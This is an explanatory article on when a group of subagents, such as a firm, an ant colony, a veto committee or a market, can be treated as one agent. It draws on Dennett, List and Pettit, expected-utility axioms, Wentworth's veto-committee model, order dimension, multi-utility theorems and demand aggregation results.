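# Composite agents: when a coalition of subagents acts as one agent

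## What it means for a group of agents to act as one

A composite agent is a system of several agents that people also describe as an agent in its own right. The agents inside it are its members, or subagents. Such descriptions are common in ordinary speech, economics and biology, and they cover systems that otherwise share little.

When a firm considers selling in a new country, its sales department may expect growth, its finance department may worry about the cost, and part of the board may prefer to buy a competitor at home. If the firm opens an office abroad after months of argument, banks and rivals then speak of what the firm wants. An ant colony whose nest has broken open also has to choose, in its case between sites for a new nest. Scouts each inspect a site or two, and those that find a good one lead nestmates to it. Few of the ants, perhaps none, have seen every site, yet the colony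 usually ends up together in one nest. A person sitting at a desk at midnight may likewise want both to finish a piece of work and to go to bed.

A company's employees, a colony's insects and a person's wishes are very different parts, but the same question arises about each whole. When is it right to treat it as one agent with beliefs and goals, even though its parts have conflicting aims of their own? To answer this, we need an account of what an agent is and of what a single agent's choices look like, so that we can compare the composite's choices with them.

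### Agency as a matter of prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tied agency to prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the material and assumes the thing will work as designed. For example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

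The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting a system when even its design is out of reach. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. For example, a chess player may expect the computer to leave a knight alone because taking it would lose the computer a rook. Dennett's thesis is that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. His later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), adds that such a system qualifies "whatever its innards". That clause makes the idea useful for composites, since the innards can be departments or ants as well as neurons.

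The criterion can seem far too broad. Dennett raised this objection himself, noting that the lectern in his lecture room could be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but he answered that it adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) addresses the same problem mathematically. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, so if it assigns every outcome the same number, any choice maximises it. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if its way of choosing differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it.

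A corporation passes this kind of test easily. If a supplier doubles its price, the firm will look for another supplier; if a rival leaves the market, the firm will probably raise its own prices. An analyst can make dozens of such forecasts without knowing who works there. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives the example of the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a particular moment. Each pedestrian is an agent with somewhere to go, but the crowd does not pass the test. If it starts to rain, most of them will hurry for shelter, but an observer can predict this from what each one wants, and attributing beliefs and goals to the crowd as well would add nothing.

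Groups that fall between a corporation and a crowd are harder to classify. List excludes workers on strike and villagers who jointly provide a public good, because he thinks the agency stays with the individuals even though they act together. Jørgensen and colleagues are more liberal. Their candidates include a jazz ensemble that improvises without a leader and even a market of buyers and sellers who want opposite things. They look only at behaviour, so they require neither a hierarchy nor a common purpose.

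Dennett argued that even if agency depends on what helps an observer to predict, it rests on patterns that exist whether or not anyone looks for them. He imagined Martians who can compute the motion of every particle on Wall Street and so have no use for beliefs and desires. They could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would miss the fact that countless other finger movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

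The point applies fairly well to composites. A firm's purchasing manager orders steel, and if she had been ill, her deputy would have ordered much the same steel. To the extent that members are replaceable in this way, describing the firm as an agent captures a regularity that a list of its staff does not. If everything depends on which manager is working that day, the description is no longer useful and the observer has to consider the individuals. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a conversation with Filan, the researcher Jan Kulveit gave a related criterion, that an agent is a system whose description from the intentional stance is short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" replaces an enormously long physical description.

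Agency need not be all-or-nothing. Dennett held that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. There may likewise be no fact about exactly what the person at the desk at midnight wants, or what a divided board wants. Testing whether a single-agent description is accurate for a given group is a separate technical problem.

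### List and Pettit's three conditions

Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) is the standard philosophical treatment, started from what an agent must have inside it. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports, they hold three conditions to be necessary and jointly sufficient:

- The agent has representational states, which encode how things are (beliefs).
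- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (desires or goals).
- It has a capacity to process these states and to act on their basis.

The firm that enters a foreign market has sales forecasts and accounts, a plan that its board adopted, and a staff and budget to carry it out. The ant colony's equivalent is less obvious, but the number of ants gathered at each site could serve as a record of how good the site is, which no single ant carries. The pedestrians share nothing like this. Each has a belief about the weather, but no procedure turns those beliefs into a view that the crowd acts on.

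Dennett holds that being an agent consists in being successfully predictable from the intentional stance, whereas List explicitly treats such prediction as good evidence that the three conditions hold, evidence that can mislead. A shell company whose every decision comes from a parent company may be thoroughly predictable as pursuing goals, but the forecasts and plans are the parent's. List can say that the shell only looks like an agent, while Dennett would have to find some prediction that fails. The two views differ less as behaviour becomes richer. Dennett argued this with a thermostat: to make it respond sensibly to shivering occupants, fuel prices and the Winnipeg winter, an engineer would have to complicate its inner structure so much that few other structures could produce the same behaviour. The dispute therefore matters most for simple or borderline composites.

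List argues from two premises that some organised groups really do meet the conditions for agency, so talk of what a company intends need not be shorthand for what its managers intend. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of how these groups behave without ascribing agency to them. Economists, for example, apply models of rational choice to firms, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. The second is that if we need a property to explain something, we have provisional reason to think the property is real, as with gravity. List even suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the textbook picture of a self-interested utility maximiser better than any human does.

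The premise about indispensability is the weaker one. If committee members misreport their views to steer the result, the committee's decision depends on what each member stands to gain, and an observer who has worked out those incentives may no longer need to consider the committee's own beliefs and goals. This worry seems serious for a small committee but less so for a large firm, since outsiders predict what large firms will do every day without knowing their office politics. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) raises the broader doubt whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account of how individuals coordinate their intentions.

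According to List, a group can be a single agent even when its members are in deep and lasting conflict over its direction, as long as observers still need to ascribe agency to the group to explain what it does overall.

The same thought applies to a single mind, and its modern form comes from Marvin Minsky. According to the Academy of Achievement, he and Seymour Papert began to formulate it in the early 1970s, and his book *The Society of Mind* appeared in 1986. Its *Prologue* proposes that a mind consists of many small processes, which Minsky calls agents, "each mindless by itself". In *The World of Blocks*, a child's agent Builder makes towers by calling on simpler agents. One of these, Add, must call on others to find a block and place it. The section on *Conflict* introduces Wrecker, an agent that aims to knock towers down. Minsky supposes that a long conflict between Builder and Wrecker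 weakens the agent above them, Play-with-Blocks, and then the agent above that, Play, until Eat or Sleep takes over. The person at the desk may go to bed for the same reason, without having settled which wish was stronger.

### Preferences, axioms and expected utility

Decision theory gives the precise account of what one agent's choices look like. It starts from a preference relation. Write A ≽ B when the agent finds option A at least as good as option B. The agent strictly prefers A if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and it is indifferent if both hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins with two axioms:

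- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

With a finite number of options, these two axioms hold exactly when one can give each option a number so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters. If an agent ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holiday destinations, the utilities 900, 2 and 1 represent its preferences just as well as 3, 2 and 1.

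To measure how much better one option is than another, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries, that is, options which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. This takes two more axioms, which Demski also sets out on the Alignment Forum:

- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
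- *Independence*: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above zero. Mixing both options with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

The summary *Expected-Utility Axioms* calls a version of independence the substitution axiom, which describes how the proof uses it. In the three-city example, suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. By continuity, there is some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, that the agent finds exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. In a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, independence lets us replace Bangkok with its equivalent lottery, so the toss is worth the same as a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff. Any lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to a single chance of Cardiff, and the agent prefers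 the lottery with the larger chance. The agent therefore prefers a 2/5 chance of Cardiff to the coin toss, since 0.4 is more than 0.375.

That reduced chance is the expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes of each outcome's probability times its utility. More generally, by the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when the expected value of u is higher for A. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so the scale 0, 3/4, 1 could as well be 1, 4, 5.

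By the theorem, a firm is coherent, meaning that it counts as an expected utility maximiser, if its choices satisfy the axioms, even if nobody in it has ever written down a utility function or calculated an expected utility. The zero and unit of each agent's utility scale are arbitrary, so utilities cannot be compared across agents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two people with identical preferences over the three cities may differ enormously in how much they care, so one cannot simply add up the members' utilities to get the group's.

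Completeness is the most disputed of the four axioms. It holds automatically if a preference is just a disposition to choose, because the agent must end up doing something. But if a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another, an agent may have no such judgement, and many philosophers think that rationality does not require one. The standard example of a composite agent with incomplete preferences is a committee in which every member has a veto.

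### A money pump

Transitivity has a more practical defence, which the encyclopedia traces to Donald Davidson and colleagues in 1955. Suppose a firm rents office A and strictly prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. No utility function can represent this cycle, since A would need a higher number than itself. Because each preference is strict, the firm will pay some small fee for each improvement, say 100 dollars. An agent who controls the leases offers B in exchange for A and 100 dollars, and the firm accepts. It then pays 100 dollars to move from B to C, and another 100 to move from C to A. The firm is back in its original office with 300 dollars less. Ten rounds cost it 3,000 dollars, although it approved of every trade.

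The argument assumes that the firm judges each offer separately as it arrives. If the firm foresaw the whole series, it could refuse the first offer, but it would then be turning down an option it prefers to what it has. Cyclic preferences therefore expose an agent to loss without making the loss certain. Composites may be more vulnerable than individuals because three departments could handle the three moves, each with good reasons, without anyone noticing the cycle.

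### Coherence, service to the members, and survival

Discussions of group agency often conflate three questions: whether the composite's behaviour fits one utility function, whether that function serves the members, and whether the composite stays together. A composite that can't be money-pumped may still serve its members badly, and it may not last.

The axioms rule out certain patterns of choice, but they don't determine whose interests the resulting utility function reflects. For example, a firm can maximise profit with perfect consistency while paying its staff as little as it can.

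It is hard to tell whether the function serves the members, as Kulveit's example of a cult in the conversation with Filan shows. The members seem to have lost some of their agency to the cult, yet they approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions agree closely with whatever the cult pursues. Comparing the two therefore wouldn't reveal the harm. One would have to look at something else, perhaps at what the members wanted before they joined. Kulveit contrasts the cult with a well-functioning family, whose members can do more because they belong to it. He draws the same contrast within a person, where one desire may suppress the rest like a dictator or each desire may gain from being part of the whole.

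A composite agent's survival depends on whether its parts keep playing their roles. In Kulveit's account, too much agency can move from the whole to its parts, and the whole then weakens or disintegrates. He describes cancer as a case where one part breaks its contract with the others.

Most combinations of answers are possible. A group of friends whose choices among restaurants form a cycle is incoherent, but its members enjoy themselves and the group may last for thirty years. A wartime alliance can pursue a single aim consistently, benefit every member, and still dissolve the week after victory. The answers are causally linked, however. Members whom the composite serves badly have a reason to leave once they have somewhere else to go, and a firm that pays a fee on every turn of a cycle has less money to keep its members.

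## Committees in which every member has a veto

A committee in which every member can block a change is the simplest composite that no single utility function describes. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth built a general argument on this example. He started from the usual reason for treating a system as an agent, that it either maximises some utility function or wastes resources. That reason counts against cyclic preferences, such as those of the firm that paid 300 dollars to end up in its own office. According to Wentworth, it does not count against incomplete preferences, and a committee of utility maximisers is the natural way to describe a system that has them.

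### Keeping the pizza one has

Wentworth's example involves four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. A committee of two holds one of them and considers offers to exchange it. One member wants pepperoni and does not care about mushrooms, the other wants mushrooms and does not care about pepperoni, and an exchange goes ahead only if neither objects. If each member assigns utility 1 to a pizza with the right topping and 0 to any other, every pizza is a point in two dimensions:

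| | Pepperoni member: 0 | Pepperoni member: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mushroom member: 1** | Mushroom | Both |
| **Mushroom member: 0** | Plain cheese | Pepperoni |

The committee accepts any move upwards, to the right, or both, because such a move lowers nobody's utility. It will therefore trade plain cheese for any of the other three pizzas, and trade either single-topping pizza for the one with both toppings. But a move from mushroom to pepperoni goes right and down, so the mushroom member votes no. The pepperoni member blocks the reverse move, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it has.

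The committee is not indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom. As Wentworth notes, an indifferent agent would switch back and forth as long as switching cost nothing. It would also switch for any bonus, however small. Suppose each member values getting their preferred topping at 5 dollars, and an outsider offers to replace the committee's mushroom pizza with a pepperoni one and pay each member 1 dollar. The mushroom member would give up something they value at 5 dollars in return for 1 dollar, so they veto the offer. The pepperoni member would veto the reverse offer for the same reason. The outsider would have to pay each member at least 5 dollars to get the committee to switch.

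The bonus also proves that no utility function fits the committee's preferences. A utility function must give two options the same number if the agent prefers neither. The committee has no preference between mushroom and pepperoni, or between mushroom and pepperoni with a dollar for each member, so all three options must get the same number. But both members would rather have pepperoni with the dollar than without it, so those two options need different numbers.

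Wentworth considers a looser substitute, which he calls a weak utility function. It requires only that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred option has the higher number. Because the committee's preferences contain no cycle, one can order the pizzas so that each comes after any the committee likes less, then number them by position: plain cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, both 3. Swapping pepperoni and mushroom would work equally well. However, an observer who relied on either numbering would expect the committee to trade one single topping for the other, which it never does.

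One could restore an ordinary utility function by defining outcomes in more detail, for instance by assigning utility to having the same pizza at one o'clock as at noon. But that function would no longer be about toppings, and the same method would explain almost any reluctance to change.

The committee's preferences leave some choices open. If it has plain cheese and can take either pepperoni or mushroom, neither member objects to either move, so the result may depend on which topping someone proposes first. The committee then keeps that topping until someone offers both.

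For all its stubbornness, the committee is safe from the money pump that caught the firm. Every exchange it accepts leaves each member at least as well off as before, so no series of exchanges can bring it back to the same pizza with less money. (Wentworth later changed his mind about such committees, because the members could gain by making binding deals with each other.)

*Why Subagents?* extends the model to preferences that depend on history. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. Nobody can move directly between the two, so the traveller has no preference between them, and the veto model applies to the enlarged set of states. His main real-world example is a market, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders.

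### How many members a ranking needs

Wentworth claims that a veto committee can represent any preferences without cycles. The mathematics behind this goes back at least to *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941), in which Dushnik and Miller studied rankings that leave some pairs of options uncompared. Several complete rankings of the same options can be combined into one, possibly incomplete, ranking that places x below y exactly when all of them do. The *order dimension* of the combined ranking is the smallest number of complete rankings that produce it in this way. If each complete ranking belongs to one committee member, the order dimension is the smallest number of members the committee can have. It is 1 only when the combined ranking is complete.

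Suitable complete rankings always exist. Dushnik and Miller relied on Edward Szpilrajn's result that a ranking that leaves a and b uncompared can be completed either with a above b or with b above a. Doing both for every uncompared pair produces a set of complete rankings that all keep the original comparisons. For each pair the original left open, at least two of these rankings disagree, so together they agree on exactly the original comparisons. If there are finitely many options, the committee needs only finitely many members.

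The pizza committee has only one open pair, so two rankings are enough. One ranking, from worst to best, is plain cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, and both toppings. The other swaps mushroom and pepperoni. Unlike the members' own preferences, these rankings have no ties, but breaking the ties this way doesn't change any of the committee's decisions.

Some rankings need three members. Suppose olives are a third topping, and the only choices are the six pizzas with one or two toppings. The committee prefers each two-topping pizza to either of its toppings alone, and has no other preferences. If it has pepperoni and is offered mushroom with olives, at least one member has to object, so that member must rank pepperoni above mushroom with olives. Likewise, some member must rank mushroom above pepperoni with olives, and some member must rank olives above pepperoni with mushroom.

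No member can do two of these jobs. Suppose one member ranked pepperoni above mushroom with olives, and mushroom above pepperoni with olives. Like every member, this one also ranks mushroom with olives above mushroom alone, and pepperoni with olives above pepperoni alone. The member's ranking would then run from pepperoni down to mushroom with olives, mushroom, pepperoni with olives, and pepperoni again, which is a cycle. So the committee needs at least three members. Three are enough if each has a different favorite topping and looks first for it, then for the larger number of toppings.

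Mathematicians call this pattern the standard example. For n toppings, it consists of the n pizzas with one topping and the n pizzas with all but one. Dushnik and Miller proved that it needs exactly n members, half the number of options. Hiraguchi proved that no ranking of four or more options needs more than half as many members as options. *Standard Examples as Subposets of Posets* (Biró, Hamburger and Pór, 2013) reports that with eight or more options, only standard examples need that many. According to *Tree-width and dimension* (2013), Hiraguchi also proved that the number of members needed never exceeds the size of the largest set of options in which no two are comparable. Looking for standard examples does not always reveal how many members a ranking needs. *Planarity and dimension I* (2025) lists families of rankings that contain no large standard examples but need arbitrarily many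 members.

Two members are enough to produce a given pattern of preferences and deadlocks exactly when the deadlocked pairs, and no others, can be ordered transitively. In a two-member committee, the members take opposite sides on every deadlocked pair, so either member's verdicts on those pairs form a transitive ordering. Dushnik and Miller proved the converse: if such an ordering exists, two members are enough.

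Any preferences without cycles fit some veto committee, so saying that a group's preferences fit one is informative mainly when the committee is small. With ten toppings there are 1,024 possible pizzas. If a group prefers one pizza to another only when the first has all the second's toppings and at least one more, ten members account for all the group's preferences. But some preferences over 1,024 options need 512 members, and a list of 512 complete rankings hardly summarises them.

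### Committees that choose between lotteries

The pizza committee faces no uncertainty, and Wentworth left the extension to uncertain outcomes as an open problem. Economists had already solved part of it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether one should treat the completeness axiom as valid, and Robert Aumann found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (both quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*).

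In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without that axiom. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, Aumann's utility function gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility does not imply a preference. Wentworth's weak utility function is the same idea. Aumann (1964) published a correction because one of the theorems was false as stated. The theorem does hold when finitely many linear functions define the preferences, which for a committee means finitely many members.

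To recover the preferences exactly, one needs a set of utility functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved what economists call the multi-utility theorem. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms, in particular transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, but perhaps not completeness. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

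p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. If U contains a single function, this is the von Neumann-Morgenstern representation. If it contains several, each has in effect a veto. The theorem requires the possible prizes to form a compact metric space, a condition that any finite list of prizes meets, as do all sums of money from 0 to 1,000 dollars.

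The reason is geometric and easiest to see with finitely many prizes, where each lottery is a list of probabilities. By independence, whether the agent accepts p in exchange for q depends only on the differences between the two lists. If it accepts two such changes, it also accepts any mixture of them, so the acceptable changes form a wedge with its tip at "no change". Continuity ensures that the wedge includes its edges. Cutting away everything on the wrong side of a set of flat surfaces through the tip produces any such wedge, and one surface is enough if the ranking is complete. Each surface corresponds to one utility function, and the changes on its wrong side are those that lower that function's expected value.

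Lotteries also allow the pizza committee to be truly indifferent between options. With the utilities in the table, a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom is worth 1/2 to each member, and so is a coin toss between the pizza with both toppings and plain cheese. Neither member minds which coin toss the committee has, and adding a dollar for each member to either one would make the committee prefer it. The committee also has no preference between a coin toss and a guaranteed pepperoni pizza, but it is not indifferent between them. The pepperoni member would gain 1/2 from the guaranteed pepperoni and the mushroom member would lose 1/2, so one of them would veto a switch in either direction, and the committee again keeps what it has.

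With infinitely many possible outcomes, a committee may not exist. McCarthy and colleagues prove that independence and a basic form of continuity guarantee that a suitable set of utility functions exists if the space of options has countably many independent directions. In every larger space, some preferences satisfy both axioms but have no such set.

The multi-utility theorem does not prove all of Wentworth's conjecture. He hoped to show that any system that avoids wasting resources behaves like a committee, even under uncertainty, while Dubra and colleagues assume the independence axiom. Their lotteries also have known probabilities, so committee members cannot disagree about how likely anything is.

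### Whether the members are real

Because human choices look highly dependent on history, Wentworth also proposes that they approximate the choices of a committee. He thinks this gives a theoretical basis to the idea that people have many internal subagents with competing wants that constantly negotiate over what to do, but the theorems support much less than that.

Much of the result comes from the veto rule rather than from the subagents. If the pepperoni member decided everything and the mushroom member only broke ties, the same committee would have complete preferences. If three members vote by majority, their preferences can be cyclic. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives a representation even for preferences that violate transitivity, as long as they satisfy independence. It follows a model by Hara, Ok and Riella in which a change goes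 ahead if every member of at least one coalition accepts it. So if a theorist is free to choose the rule, the claim that a system consists of subagents excludes very little. Adding that each subagent has a veto excludes much more, but this needs its own evidence.

For a human mind, that evidence is doubtful. In the discussion below *Why Subagents?*, one reader asked whether a majority of subagents might decide what a person attends to. Another replied that not every subagent has to agree, because only some are strong enough to block a given decision, and an observer who looks only at those will see something like a unanimous committee. This is plausible, but it lets the committee's membership change from one decision to the next, so the model can predict decisions only if someone can say beforehand which subagents will be strong enough to block them.

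Preferences can also be incomplete without any conflict of aims. Suppose a café owner cares only about profit and is choosing between a terrace and an indoor room. The terrace would earn 1,000 dollars on a dry day and nothing on a wet one, while the room would earn 600 dollars in any weather. She can't narrow the chance of rain beyond 20 to 60 per cent, so the terrace's expected earnings are between 400 and 800 dollars a day. If she switches plans only when the new one looks at least as good on every estimate, she will keep whichever plan she has, even if offered a 50-dollar bonus to switch. She behaves like the pizza committee, with estimates in place of members, but estimates of rain are not agents.

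Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call this indecisiveness in beliefs and distinguish it from indecisiveness in tastes, where the agent has one probability estimate and several utility functions. Limited computation can have a similar effect. A person who has no time to compare two pension plans may stay with the present one even if offered a small discount on the other, because the discount may not be worth the hours of reading. To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask whether more information or time would resolve the indecision. A reliable weather forecast would settle the café owner's choice, and a free week might settle the pension, but the pizza committee could learn everything about pizza and still be deadlocked.

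Even when aims conflict, a representation does not show what is inside the system. One person who likes both toppings and follows the rule "never give up a topping" accepts and refuses the same exchanges of pizza as the committee of two, and so does a computer program that looks up each offer in a table. Behaviour also does not determine who the members are. Suppose the pizza committee gains a third member whose utility is the average of the other two. This member accepts every change that the first two accept, so the addition never affects a decision, and no record of exchanges could show whether the third member exists. Dubra and colleagues prove that the set of utility functions is unique in a well-defined sense, but that sense has to allow for additions of this kind.

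One has to interfere with the system to find real members. If the member who prefers mushroom goes on holiday and loses the vote, the committee will exchange its mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. The single person who follows the rule has no members to remove. A utility function also meets at most one of List and Pettit's three conditions for agency, the one about goals.

Defenders of the veto model say they mean it to describe behaviour, just as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem describes a firm's choices and not its calculations. A committee of utility functions can summarise which changes a system will accept, even if the system has no separate parts. This model also needs fewer assumptions than a single utility function, because it does not require complete preferences. This is a good defence of the theorems, and of Wentworth's advice to try a committee wherever one would otherwise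 use a utility function.

The defence does not cover Wentworth's prediction about the brain. He asks whether a future scan of all the connections in a human brain would reveal one optimiser or several that negotiate with each other. He suspects that neither picture is complete, but he would bet that the second is much closer to the truth. He may be right, but incomplete preferences are poor evidence for it, because the café owner has them too. Better evidence would resemble the mushroom member's holiday, such as an injury or a drug that removed one of a person's objections and left the others unchanged.

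## Markets whose preferences depend on their history

In a market, as in a veto committee, an exchange goes ahead only if everyone taking part agrees. Financial markets are also the usual example of a system that is hard to exploit, because a trader who notices that a share is underpriced will buy it until the price is right. Even so, *Why Subagents?* argues that a market generally has no utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is divided among the traders. This division is a hidden state, since an observer can't work it out from prices and total purchases alone.

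### Two traders and a bet

Suppose trader A always spends 80% of her wealth on apples and 20% on bread, while trader B does the reverse. An apple and a loaf each cost $1.

| Wealth of A and B | A buys | B buys | The market buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 40 apples, 10 loaves | 10 apples, 40 loaves | 50 apples, 50 loaves |
| 80 and 20 | 64 apples, 16 loaves | 4 apples, 16 loaves | 68 apples, 32 loaves |

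Prices and total wealth are the same in both rows, but A may have won a 30-dollar bet against B between Monday and Friday. An outsider who doesn't know about the bet sees the market buy different baskets on the two days for no visible reason.

A single utility maximiser could do this only if it were indifferent between the two baskets, since it could have afforded either one on both days. The market is not indifferent. Suppose that on Monday, after the traders have bought their 50 apples and 50 loaves, an outsider offers them 18 apples for 18 loaves, which would give them Friday's basket. They will refuse. Each trader already has the best basket that 50 dollars can buy, so any other basket she likes at least as much must cost more than 50 dollars. To leave neither trader worse off, the new combined basket would have to be worth more than 100 dollars, but it is worth exactly 100. On Friday,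 the traders would refuse the reverse exchange for the same reason.

Like the committee with its mushroom pizza, the market would keep what it has even if the outsider added a small bonus to Monday's offer. Suppose A's utility is apples^0.8 × loaves^0.2 and B's is apples^0.2 × loaves^0.8, which produces exactly these spending habits. The outsider would then have to add nearly five apples and five loaves before the traders could divide the total without leaving either worse off.

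Like that committee, the market is safe from a money pump because every trader accepts only exchanges that leave her at least as well off.

### Splitting one state into several

Choices that look inconsistent from outside can become consistent once the description includes the hidden state. If each city is one state, the preferences of Wentworth's traveller between New York and Boston form a cycle. The cycle disappears if each state also includes the route:

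- New York via Washington is better than Boston via Washington.
- Boston via Philadelphia is better than New York via Philadelphia.

Wentworth mentions only the two New Yorks, but Boston must also be split. If it were not, New York via Washington would rank above Boston, and Boston above New York via Philadelphia. By transitivity, the traveller would prefer one New York to the other, which is what splitting New York was meant to avoid.

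A veto committee of two can represent the preferences over the four states. One member ranks both Washington states above both Philadelphia states, the other does the opposite, and they agree within each pair. The members' only role is to stop the committee from preferring a state with one history to a state with the other, and neither member corresponds to anything the traveller wants.

A market's full state consists of its goods and the division of wealth. The market has no preference between the 50–50 and 80–20 divisions, because B would veto giving A 30 dollars, and A would veto the reverse. The same visible trade can change the division of wealth in different ways, depending on how the traders share the proceeds. *Why Subagents?* counts a trade as acceptable if at least one way of sharing leaves nobody worse off.

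If states were split so that every possible past had its own, no system would ever return to a state it had left, and even the firm that paid 300 dollars to end up back in its own office would look consistent. Wentworth allows a split only where later preferences depend on the route taken. The firm wants to leave office A for office B whether it has just arrived in town or has been round the cycle ten times, so office A remains one state and the firm's preferences are still cyclic. With the two traders, the split is justified because trader A buys more when she is richer, and anyone with access to the accounts could check how rich she is.

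### When a market does have a utility function

For more than a century, economists have studied when a group of consumers has a representative agent, a single imagined consumer whose choices match the group's. W. M. Gorman's 1953 answer, the best known, uses Engel curves, which show how much of a good a person buys at each level of income. As Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) explain, total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if all consumers' Engel curves are straight lines with a common slope.

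Gorman's condition requires everyone to spend an extra dollar in the same way. Trader A spends 80 cents of it on apples and trader B only 20, so moving 30 dollars from B to A adds 30 × 0.6 = 18 apples to the total, which is the difference between Monday and Friday. The condition still allows some differences in taste. Suppose A always bought ten apples first and B ten loaves first, and each then divided the rest of their money equally between the two goods. As long as both could afford their first ten, moving money between them would not affect the total.

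That condition is still very demanding. In *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024) conclude that Gorman's representative "almost never exists". In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv asked instead for a representative whose preferences have the same structure as the population's, and found that this also puts strong restrictions on individuals, such as requiring their utility to be linear in what they receive.

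A representative is much easier to find if it may depend on the division of wealth. Eisenberg (1958), in *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, proved that one exists if every consumer has a fixed income and proportional preferences, meaning that someone with twice the money buys twice as much of everything. (Economists call such preferences homothetic.) If consumer k has utility function u_k and a share β_k of total income, the group's utility for a basket x is

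U(x) = the largest value of u_1(x_1)^β_1 × u_2(x_2)^β_2 × … × u_m(x_m)^β_m

over all ways of dividing x among the m consumers. The income shares are exponents, so richer consumers count for more.

Traders A and B have proportional preferences. When they are equally rich, the exponent on apples in the market's utility function is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. At 80 and 20 it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Each function predicts the market's purchases at any prices, as long as the division of wealth stays the same. For example, if apples cost 2 dollars on Friday, the market would still spend 68 dollars on them and get 34. The market therefore has a different utility function for each division of wealth, and none that covers them all. (Wentworth argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that traders who can sign contracts with each other would restore a representative agent.)

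Eisenberg's formula is awkward to use because it requires finding the best division of every basket. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev found it simpler to use the expenditure function, which gives the least a consumer must spend at given prices to reach one unit of utility. The logarithm of the group's expenditure function is the income-weighted average of the logarithms of the members' expenditure functions. They also describe a group in which each person buys only one good, different from everyone else's. Together these people behave exactly like one consumer who spends a fixed share of income on each good.

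### How little carries over from the members to the whole

Eisenberg's fixed incomes are a serious restriction. Most people earn money by selling something, whether labour or apples, so a change in prices also changes who is rich. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu asked what total demand looks like in such an economy if every consumer is an ordinary utility maximiser. They studied excess demand, which is what people want to have at given prices minus what they already own. As Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains, three properties carry over from the individuals to the total:

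- Excess demand changes continuously with prices.
- Its total value is zero at any prices, because everyone pays for purchases with sales.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that the group need not inherit any other property from its members. For any function with these three properties, there are consumers with textbook preferences whose total excess demand equals it at all prices above some minimum, which can be as close to zero as one likes. The group may therefore choose x when it could have had y, and later choose y when it could have had x, which no single consumer with textbook preferences would do.

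Making the consumers more alike doesn't solve the problem. Mantel showed that it persists with proportional preferences, so Eisenberg's result needs the fixed incomes. Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that it persists even if everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income.

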